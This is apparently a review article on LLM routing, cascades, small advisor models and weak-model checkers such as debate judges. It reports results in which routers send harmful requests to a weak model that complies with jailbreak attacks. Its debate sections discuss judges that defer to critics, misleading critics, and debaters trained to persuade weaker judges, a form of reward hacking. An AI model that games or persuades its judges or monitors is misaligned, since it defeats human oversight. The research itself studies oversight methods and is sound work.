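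In the revised version, from November 2026, Lai and colleagues keep the finding but say that close scores are not enough to explain it, because random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. They tested this by adding different kinds of error to artificial scores. On RouterBench, errors with no direction favoured the expensive model 50.0% of the time. Adding a small bonus for models that were stronger on the training data raised that to 79.3%. When they shuffled the same bonuses among the models at random, the figure fell to 48.7%.

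Two other checks support the new diagnosis. Routers chose the strongest model too often even on the queries they had trained on, so the problem isn't only a failure to generalize. Replacing predicted costs with actual ones also made little difference. The survey by Moslem and Kelleher still gives the original explanation.

How to fix a router depends on why it chooses strong models too often. If the cause were random errors, more accurate scores would be the obvious fix. If the cause is a consistent bias toward strong models, the router also needs a way to select the cheaper of two equally good ones.

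### Breaking ties by cost

EquiRouter, the remedy that Lai and colleagues propose, learns from pairs of models. For each training query, it learns to rank the model that did clearly better higher, or the cheaper one if the two did equally well. The tolerance for counting two results as equal is zero on benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, and 0.005 on MixInstruct, which uses continuous quality scores. EquiRouter also learns a representation of each model and combines it with the query, so the ranking can change from one query to the next.

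Lai and colleagues measured the lowest cost at which a router matched the accuracy of the strongest single model. The table gives that cost as a share of the cost of using the strongest model for every query:

| Benchmark | Best competing router | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the cost tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 97.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| MMR-Bench (images and text) | 99.0% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
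| MixInstruct | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| RouterEval | 87.2% | 77.8% | 78.8% |

EquiRouter saved about 5% to 22% compared with always using the strongest model. On MixInstruct and RouterEval, however, costs were estimated from model size, so the savings there aren't measured in money.

The tie-break accounts for little of this. On RouterBench it saved 0.2 percentage points, less than the normal variation of about 0.6 points between runs with different random seeds. Its effect on MixInstruct was 1.5 points. In a separate five-seed test on MixInstruct, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.005 saved 1.16 points, so the effect seems real but small. Most of EquiRouter's advantage must come from the rest of its design. Without the ranking objective, it failed to match the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks.

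The comparison with other routers is also fragile. When 60% of RouterBench was used for training instead of 40%, the router MIRT matched GPT-4 at 88.7% of GPT-4's cost, while EquiRouter needed 91.9%. In the main test, MIRT had not matched GPT-4 at any budget, although its best accuracy was only 0.12 points below EquiRouter's. A router that misses GPT-4's accuracy by a tenth of a point can appear to save nothing. *When Routing Collapses* reported that EquiRouter saved about 17% on RouterBench compared with the best earlier router, but the revised version reports 8.6%.

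In tests by Lu and colleagues, EquiRouter averaged 76.79% accuracy when the scoring didn't penalize cost, just behind nearest neighbours at 76.95%. It was also close to the leading routers when the scoring did penalize cost. EquiRouter may make better use of cheap models, but it hasn't solved how to identify the queries those models can answer.

Lai and colleagues found that a simpler method, subtracting the same price from every predicted score, worked less well than EquiRouter. A router trained this way peaked at 78.5% on RouterBench, compared with 80.6% for EquiRouter, and did not match GPT-4 at any budget. With more training data, it matched GPT-4 but saved almost nothing. Using one price for all queries discourages use of the strong model even on queries that need it.

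### Routing by subject

A router can over-select the strong model on one subject and the weak model on another. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers trained on preferences between models' answers. Their test queries included simple arithmetic and programming exercises, which they chose as ones the weak model could answer as well as the strong one. The routers sent 98–100% of the simplest arithmetic questions and 92–100% of the simplest programming questions to the strong model, GPT-4o, whereas random selection would have sent about half.

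Overall figures can hide that a router is sorting queries by subject rather than difficulty. RouteLLM, the project behind these routers, reported good results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. According to Moslem and Kelleher, its best router recovered half of the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending GPT-4 only 13.4% of the queries, compared with 49% for random routing. When Kassem and colleagues broke MT-Bench down by subject, with GPT-4o as the strong model, the routers sent it at least 75% of the programming questions, while one sent it only 20% of the writing questions. If GPT-4o usually gives better answers to programming questions, a router that recognizes only the subject will send it the easy ones too.

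The same tendency was dangerous with harmful requests. Two of the three routers sent at least 92% of these to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every attack in the test. GPT-4o refused plain harmful requests but complied with 60% of the persuasive ones. A score based only on cost and ordinary answer quality would not have revealed the problem.

Two commercial routers from Amazon did better on easy programming problems from the website LeetCode, sending 24% and 7% to their stronger models. They still sent 70% and 64% of simple arithmetic questions to those models. They used different pairs of models from the open-source routers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

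### A router that nearly always picks the cheapest model

Training can also produce the opposite failure. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) used four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. Garg and Sagtani labelled each of 12,000 training queries with the model that suited it best, generally the cheapest one that gave a fully satisfactory answer. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of the queries.

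Garg and Sagtani trained three routers to predict the label. All three chose the smallest model almost every time and scored between 79.27% and 79.40%, about what a router would get by ignoring the query. They then replaced the query information with random numbers, and separately shuffled the labels. Accuracy was 79.30% in both cases.

This happens because the objective counts every wrong choice of model as one error, whatever the consequences. If a query has a 30% chance of needing a larger model, the smallest model is still the best guess. The router therefore picks the smallest model unless a query contains enough information to overcome the imbalance. Like the routers that favoured GPT-4, these fell back on a default when they couldn't tell queries apart. The default is the model with the best average performance if a router is trained to predict performance, and the most common choice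 if it is trained to predict the right model.

The router did poorly on harder material. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 39.2%, while the largest model scored 83.3%. For example, it sent a question about supplements for a breastfed newborn to the smallest model, which answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

Garg and Sagtani partly undid the collapse by giving the rarer labels more weight. The router went back to using larger models and used all four, but it wasn't good at identifying when the larger ones were needed. It picked the labelled model only 41.6% of the time. It correctly identified 47.1% of the queries for the smallest model and 54.8% of those for the largest, but only 13.3% and 9.3% for the two in between. These four rates average about 31%, not far above the 25% expected from random choice.

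Some of the imbalance came from the labels. One of the four models, with 26 billion parameters, graded all the answers, including its own. On general knowledge questions, it often gave low marks to answers that picked the correct option. This affected the larger models most, so some queries appeared not to need them when they would have helped.

### Commercial routers and random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries. They compared each one with a router that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the stronger Opus 5, in proportions that gave it the same average cost. None of the commercial routers beat the random one. They scored between 1.0 and 10.5 percentage points lower, and the difference was larger than the margin of error in 13 of the 14 settings. The exception was a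 router that Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data.

None of the commercial routers beat random choice, even when the choice was limited to models they offered. Some didn't offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so without that limit the random router might have won just by having better models.

The test compares accuracy at equal cost, so it doesn't show how many routers overused strong models. Most of the routers spread queries over models that were neither the cheapest nor the best for their price. Wang and colleagues think the choice of models is a more likely cause of the poor results than the routing. They also found that a query's difficulty had little effect on where the routers sent it, and that the routers often sent nearly all queries from one source, such as a particular exam, to the same model.

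Ignoring difficulty is not always a mistake, because the hardest queries can be the worst ones to give to a strong model. Wang and colleagues use a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

gain from the strong model = σ(strong ability − difficulty) − σ(weak ability − difficulty)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the models' abilities are 2 and 0, their success rates on a query of difficulty 1 are 73% and 27%, a gain of 46 points. The gain is only 4 points at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail, and at difficulty −3, where both usually succeed.

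Hard queries also tend to need long answers, which cost more. When Wang and colleagues sent a fifth of the queries to the strong model, choosing the hardest ones cost about 65 times as much as choosing those with the shortest expected answers, and raised accuracy by only 1.6 points from 59.5%. A router that minimizes cost may therefore send short queries to the strong model and leave long, difficult ones to the weak model. Wang and colleagues consider this undesirable and propose rewarding routers for sending hard queries to the strong model, even when that model may also fail. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about what users want.

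Their own two-model router did take difficulty into account, but it was no more accurate than random choice. It had little to gain because Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less. By the price threshold in the worked example, sending everything to Opus would be worthwhile only if a right answer was worth more than the price of about 60 Opus calls. With such a small capability gap, most users should let the cheap model answer nearly everything.

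Keeping work with the weak model lowers answer quality more when the gap in ability between the two models is wider. Moslem and Kelleher summarize tests of an early router, Hybrid LLM, on several pairs of models. When it sent 40% of queries to the smaller model, answer quality fell by about 4% for a pair with a medium gap and by as much as 10.3% for a pair with a large one. Heavy use of a strong model is therefore evidence of a faulty router only if the weak model could have answered those queries.

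### When the local model learns alongside the rule

When the answering models are frozen, the weak one can't lose ability from getting fewer queries, but it can if developers train it together with the rule for passing queries on. Research on such joint training began with classifiers that can hand a case to a human expert, a setup called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier and its deferral rule together. The classifier can then concentrate on cases where the expert is weaker, which should help most when data or model capacity is limited. Its poor performance on the cases it hands to the expert may therefore be intended.

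Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that joint training can also leave the local classifier undertrained, which hurts the whole system. They trained a small image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added simulated experts on different dog breeds. Each new expert made the group of experts more capable, so the best possible system could only improve, but the actual classifier and the system as a whole both got worse.

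One might expect that the classifier declined because the difficult photographs went to the experts, but it still received the correct label for every training image. The problem is in how standard methods combine the labels and the experts. They treat "defer to expert 1", "defer to expert 2" and so on as extra answers that compete with the ordinary ones. The weight on each ordinary answer becomes:

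weight = probability of that answer ÷ (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Suppose the right answer for an image has a probability of 0.9 and the closest alternative has 0.1. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.06, a difference of 0.44. With ten such experts, the weights fall to 0.1 and about 0.01, a difference of 0.09. The right answer's lead is only a fifth as large, so the classifier has more trouble learning it.

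Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, PiCCE, that counts at most one expert for each training example. It picks the expert that the system currently scores highest among those that got the example right. The weights then stay close to those for a single expert, however many experts there are.

Earlier work had found a related problem in systems with only one expert and a fee for deferring to it. The fee should keep more work with the local classifier, but with the standard training formulas it also reduced the differences between answers and made the classifier harder to train. A fee can therefore weaken the local model, depending on where it enters the formula. Later methods corrected the training problem.

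These are image classifiers with simulated or human experts. Results for language model cascades are more encouraging. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) trains the small model for its role in the cascade. This small model was more accurate on the queries it kept than one trained the ordinary way, while the large model's contribution stayed about the same. On one reading comprehension task, it was also better when it had to answer every query, so the training had not reduced its overall ability there.

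Other methods train the small model to signal when its confidence is low. Moslem and Kelleher describe Self-REF, which teaches a model to mark its answers as confident or unconfident, and SATER, which trains models to give shorter answers and to decline queries when their confidence is low. Such training changes how much work reaches the strong model, but it may not change what the small model can do. If the small model learns to flag or decline queries too readily, the strong model receives queries that the small model could have answered.

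No published study of cascades appears to show a small language model losing ability because a larger model handled the hard queries. Overall accuracy could hide such a loss, since the small model may improve on the easy queries it keeps while getting worse on the hard ones it passes on. Developers could check for this by having the small model answer the passed-on queries before and after joint training.

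## A small advisor for a strong model whose weights are fixed

A small model can also work on every query by advising a stronger one. In the systems below, only the small model is trained, so training cannot make the strong one take over its work. But the small model's contribution can still disappear, because developers often replace strong models and a newer one may do just as well without the advice.

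### How Advisor Models works

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, designed a method called Advisor Models for strong models that customers can use but not retrain. The basic version has two steps:

1. A small open model, usually with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reads the problem and writes advice.
2. The strong model reads the problem and the advice, then answers.

A program or a judge model scores the strong model's answer, and GRPO uses that score to train the advisor. The strong model's answers to the same advice vary, so good advice sometimes gets a low score by chance. Averaging the scores of several answers would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found it too expensive.

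In the three-step version, the strong model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the strong model revises its answer. The advisor's job is easier because it has an attempt to check, but the number of calls to the strong model doubles.

One test used invented users with hidden preferences. A user called Matei wants ten-word reviews, but the prompt gives only his name. The advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a review of *Frankenstein* before training and 8 to 10 words after.

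### Tax returns and a rare language

On a benchmark of tax calculations, advice raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 27.4% is the relative improvement. The test set had only 25 problems, so the gain amounts to 4.6 more correct answers on average. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they must be averages over several runs. Repeating the runs reduces the noise in the models' answers but doesn't make the 25 problems more representative.

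Advice from the untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems from 64.8% to 52.0%. Asawa and colleagues used the three-step version for this task, so the bad advice probably led the model to abandon some correct first attempts.

The tax result is weak evidence about whether an advisor stays useful as its partner improves, because GPT-5.2 without advice scored only 2.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on this task.

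A translation task is more informative. The models translated into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using examples from a single book. The scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor with GPT-4o mini, then used it with other models:

| Model receiving the advice | Score alone | Score with advice | Gain |
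|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

The gain nearly vanishes with GPT-5. It is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but the test had only 50 passages. Some of the decline may have occurred because the advisor had learned what worked with GPT-4o mini. An advisor trained with GPT-5 might have helped it more.

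The advisor produced no significant gain on ordinary mathematics, even with GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor can help only if it can learn something its partner doesn't already know.

### When the strong model copies the advisor

The three translation scores differ by up to 13 points without advice but by at most 3 points with it. This suggests that the advisor largely determined the translation, whichever model produced it.

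The first version of the paper, from October 2025, supports this. It reports that the strong model often copied the advisor's output word for word on the reasoning tasks, which included translation and tax. The solver in ReMA also copied the planner. Here, the small model seems to have done much of the work for the large one. The reward allows this because it depends only on the final answer, and a complete solution counts as advice.

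If the trained advisor translates Kalamang better than GPT-4o mini does, it is the strong model on that task despite its size. Testing the advisor alone would show whether this is the case. If it scored about 45, GPT-4o mini would be adding cost without improving the translations.

### An advisor that can say nothing

Asawa and colleagues also let the strong model decide when to consult the advisor. It rarely did, and because its weights were fixed, it couldn't be trained to do so more often. Having a weaker model consult a stronger one is more promising. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a system that learns when to do this. It recovered 44–81% of the performance gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout.

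In *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the small advisor decides whether to write advice before each response from the strong model. If it instead outputs a marker that means "no advice", the strong model sees its usual prompt. An advisor that never gave advice would therefore score the same as the strong model alone, so training can safely fall back on giving no advice when advice does more harm than good.

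The advisor learns from the final score and from corrections to individual pieces of advice. After a failed task, another model reviews the record and flags up to five decisions where better advice might have helped. But some sensible corrections are useless. For example, a strong model might search for flights well without help but guess the passenger's ID number when booking. Advice to look up the number could prevent a failure, while more detailed advice about searching would change nothing.

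To filter out such corrections, AdviSD estimates whether the original advice affected the strong model's response:

effect = average over the response's tokens of (log probability with the advice − log probability without it)

The small advisor calculates these probabilities itself because the strong model's are often unavailable. Training uses a correction only if its effect, in either direction, is larger than 95% of the effects of advice from unrelated tasks. The filter doesn't apply to corrections of silent decisions, since there was no advice to remove. Training on the filtered corrections scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than training on the same number chosen at random.

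Agrawal and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter advisor on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which models use software tools over several turns. The results for trained advisors average three training runs:

| Source of advice | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained small advisor | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| The same strong model, as its own advisor | 59.2% | 60.4% |
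| Small advisor trained on the final score only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Small advisor trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The trained small advisor helped more than a second copy of the strong model did. Its advantage must come from what it learned about the tasks and its partner, because the untrained version of the same advisor slightly lowered both scores.

### How often is silence best?

In one training run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advisor stayed silent in 23.8% of decisions during the first 20 updates and 43.5% during the last 100. Some of these silences were probably mistakes, since about a fifth of the corrections used to train it in the second half of the run were for decisions where it had said nothing. The rate of silence doesn't show how often silence was best. To measure that, researchers would have to continue each task from the same point many times, with and without advice.

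AdviSD advisors raised Claude's accuracy by 8.2 points on average, so their increased silence did not mean they had become lazy agents. They may have learned which steps their partner could handle.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) compares advice with no advice more directly. For every training question, the method runs the strong model with several added strategies and once with none, then grades all the answers. If no strategy beats the plain prompt, even if some tie with it, the advisor learns not to recommend one. By contrast, a score shared by the advisor and the strong model would be the same for useless advice as for no advice.

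### Why a better partner can lose more from the same advice

Advice that helps one model can harm a better one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models and more than ten million trials. They recorded how likely a model was to give each answer, then showed it a suggested answer from a source such as a calculator or a user. If there are only two possible answers, their formula reduces to:

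new odds of the suggested answer = (old odds)^w × strength of the suggestion

The exponent w is the weight a model gives its own initial view. A rational reasoner would use 1, but on arithmetic the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own views too little weight.

Suppose an advisor is right 75% of the time, so a suggestion multiplies the odds by 3. A partner that is right 50% of the time alone improves to 62.5%, whatever its w. A partner that is right 90% of the time alone improves to about 91% if w is 1, but falls to about 77% if w is 0.4. So the same advisor can become harmful when a better model replaces its partner.

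A strong model can't be relied on to filter out wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis found that, on one type of logic problem, models adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. These suggestions did not come from trained advisors, though, and advice about how to approach a problem may be safer than a proposed answer. Asawa and colleagues found that an advisor trained on an unrelated task did not reduce the accuracy of frontier models.

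AdviSD's tests include a case where a capable model did worse with some advisors than alone. On simulated customer service for a phone company, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.5% alone, 83.3% with an untrained small advisor and 83.6% with a copy of itself as advisor. With the AdviSD advisor, which had trained on other tasks, it scored 92.4%.

### Knowledge the strong model doesn't have

Even the most capable model can't tell from the name "Matei" that this user wants a ten-word response. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini on such preferences raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836, out of a maximum of 1.

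With 100 users, listing everyone's preferred length in the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while an advisor raised it to 0.85. But if the preferences are already known, a simple program could look up Matei's entry and add only that line to the prompt, without a second model. The advisor is more useful when nobody has written the preferences down and it has to learn them from feedback.

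Koyluoglu's advisor learned things that would be harder to put in a table. If a company reports each product's percentage of sales but not its revenue in dollars, a financial agent may fill the gap with its own estimates. The advisor learned from graded answers and the agent's past failures when to warn against mistakes like this. On 220 financial research questions, an 8-billion-parameter advisor raised the score of the benchmark's leading agent from 52.9% to 56.6%. A new version of the agent would probably make different mistakes, so some of the advice would become outdated.

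Asawa and colleagues also compared advice with training the larger model, using Kalamang and an open model of 7 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter advisor raised the larger model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the larger model directly raised it to 42.4. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, so it is a reasonable substitute only when developers can't train the strong model's weights.

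### Different errors, or luck?

A weaker model could also help by succeeding where the stronger one fails. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* compared attempts by models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 7,424 mathematics problems. The smaller model had the higher success rate on 627 of them (8.4%), including some for which only it found a correct solution.

Much of this could be luck. The analysis doesn't give the number of attempts per problem or test whether the differences could be due to chance. Suppose each model tried a problem eight times, and their true success rates were 65% and 80%. The weaker model would come out ahead about 16% of the time. If half of the problems were like this and the stronger model never fell behind on the rest, luck alone would put the weaker model ahead on about 8% of all problems. The solutions that only the smaller model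 found are also weak evidence, because a stronger model that solves a problem 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

A fresh set of attempts on the same 627 problems would help settle this. If the smaller model's lead came from luck, most of it would disappear.

The training results are better evidence that the smaller model contributed something. After training on both models' attempts, the larger model averaged 60.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.5% after training on twice as many of its own attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller model's correct solutions or its mistakes were responsible. The smaller model helped only during training, since each model answered alone afterward.

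### Cheaper answers

A small advisor can be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve accuracy, as long as it reduces the strong model's work. The financial agent scored 56.6% with advice and 56.0% without it at a high-effort setting, but the advised agent cost 37% less per question. The advisor therefore replaced expensive extra work by the strong model.

Asawa and colleagues trained another advisor to help coding agents finish in fewer steps. Its reward was zero for an unsolved problem and otherwise rose from 0.5 towards 1 as the number of steps fell. GPT-5 solved about as many problems with advice as without it (79.6% compared with 78.4%), and its average number of steps fell by about 12%, from 8.1 to 7.1. The paper's headline result is a reduction about twice as large, 24.6%. GPT-5 was already efficient, so there were fewer steps to save, and the advisor's own calls offset part of the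 saving.

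## Weaker models as checkers: debate judges and trusted monitors

A small advisor is useful if it improves the strong model's answer. A checker accepts or rejects an answer, so it is useful only if it catches mistakes that the strong model made and would miss itself. If the strong model takes over the checking, the system can lose this safeguard even while its measured score goes up.

Suppose a strong model answers 90% of questions correctly. A weak checker catches 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones, so its verdicts are right 87% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). If the strong model judges its own answers and always approves them, its verdicts are right 90% of the time, but it catches no errors. A developer who chose the checker by accuracy would therefore choose the strong model and lose a useful check.

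Several debate researchers use macro-F1, which avoids this problem. It averages the checker's score for identifying right answers and its score for identifying wrong ones. The weak checker in the example gets 0.70, and the strong model that always agrees with itself gets 0.47.

### How debate works

Much of the research on weak checkers concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves:

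1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to win.

In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", a person asks where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess one claim about passports instead of comparing every destination.

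Debate can also reduce a huge calculation to a simple check. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many primes are among the first billion numbers and how many of them are in the first half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and Alice has to split it again and give a count for each part. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

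Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Real debaters don't always find the best argument and judges make mistakes, so debate's success in practice depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In their first experiment, two programs argued about handwritten digits by revealing pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

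### Who earns a reward for what

In debate, the debaters compete for reward instead of sharing it, and the judge gains nothing when either side wins. Because human judges are expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their verdicts, and that model would learn to be accurate. If the judge instead shared a solver's reward for accepted answers, it would earn the most by accepting everything.

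The judges in the experiments below are frozen models or humans, but a debater can still take over a judge's work if the judge repeats the more persuasive debater's answer instead of weighing the arguments. The judge's verdicts would then depend on the debaters' skill at persuasion.

### The judge alone, with one advisor and with two debaters

Researchers usually compare debate with two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers alone, which shows how accurate it is without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer. If the judge is more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the opposing argument probably helped.

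Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), longer debates did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

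Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Selecting and revising the debaters' arguments to make them more persuasive, without training the debaters, helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate did not consistently do better than the judge alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters telling the judge facts from the hidden text, which doesn't require the judge to become better at checking.

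Carro and colleagues tested all three arrangements without training any of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the lone advisor. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a subject such as supersonic aircraft, then read the arguments and chose again. The lone advisor argued for the true statement in half the runs and for the false one in the rest.

| Judge | Before and after one advisor | Before and after a debate |
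|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Not tested | 72.3% → 47.5% |

People improved after a debate but not after hearing one advisor. Judging by the percentages, the number of correct participants in the debate group rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. But this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the subject. It finished about 9 points above the group with one advisor, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

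Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with either kind of advice than on its own. With one advisor, its accuracy fell by as much as it would have if it had copied the advisor's answer on about 23% of the questions and kept its own on the rest. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge in the table, answered correctly more often than not on its own but was only about as accurate as a coin toss after the debate.

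GPT-5.2 did improve, so these results don't rule out that model judges can use a debate. The model judges also had less to learn from the debaters than the people did, probably because their training data had already covered many of the facts.

A judge that can express doubt is safer to rely on than one that must always give a firm verdict, which is why *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* asked judges for probabilities. In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, 61.3% of judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% among people who were at least 85% confident. Those people made up only 27.6% of the total, so most cases would have needed another check.

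### Weighing arguments or repeating them

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge weighed the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also reviewed what judges wrote. In their tests, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model critiques the solution and can agree or disagree with the proposer, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compared this with the proposer arguing alone, and trained none of the models.

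The capability gap in the table is based on how often each model solved the problems alone. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, as a share of the correct verdicts that were reviewed.

| Strong model and weaker judge | Capability gap | Macro-F1 gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 8.5 points | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
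| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 8.7 points | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.2 points | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (visual logic) | 31.7 points | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (visual logic) | 50.0 points | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |

The capability gap did not predict which pairs benefited. The first two pairs had almost the same gap, but only the larger Qwen pair gained. Its gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

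Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to verify. The three pairs that improved met both conditions, and the other two met neither. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

In the gpt-oss pair, the judge largely stopped checking once a critic was present, but its macro-F1 barely changed. This is close to a role takeover, and a reader looking only at the score would miss it. The critic was no better than the judge, so relying on it made little difference in this test. A critic that made different mistakes, or tried to mislead the judge, might have done more damage.

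Debate helped the other judges mostly by reducing how often they accepted wrong solutions. On the three pairs that improved, that rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. This matters if the verdicts will be used as rewards, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the solver to produce more like it.

On those three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 also ended within 3 points of the critic's own. A removal test that used the critic's verdict instead of the judge's would probably show little loss, even though the judge was checking the work. The reason to keep the judge is that it might resist a misleading critic, but these tests did not include critics told to mislead.

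A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged on the three pairs that improved. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore use one solution, one critique and one judgment instead of a longer debate.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

A larger capability gap between the judge and the debaters gives the judge more to learn, but also makes the arguments harder to evaluate. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best at an intermediate gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn much from them, while the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Human judges improved even though their gap was presumably the largest, so a simple measure of capability can't explain all the results.

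*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many more pairs by giving each model separate Elo ratings for debating and judging. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points between them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not better debaters.

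If the judges had only repeated the more persuasive side's answer, their own ability should have mattered less. But more capable judges may have known more of the answers before the debate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges' ratings barely improved with general ability.

Engels and colleagues estimate that debate oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time when the general gap is 400 points. This is the highest figure among the four oversight games they studied, but it is barely better than chance. A judge choosing between two debaters at random would succeed 50% of the time, while random players in the other games would almost never win.

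The weakest judges may do better if their advisors cooperate than if they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two advisors settle their disagreement step by step, so that the judge can check how they reached agreement. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisors, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges.

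Cooperation between the advisors makes the judge's work simpler but may make the check less independent. If both make the same mistake, their agreement gives the judge no warning. Competition doesn't guarantee a warning either, but it gives the critic a reason to look for the mistake.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

None of the language-model experiments described so far trained the debaters. Training pressures the strong model to raise its reward, which it can do by getting better at the task or at persuading the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic changes the outcome in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward.

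The strong model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They worked on math problems like those in a well-known high school competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself. The strong model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the capability gap opened during training.

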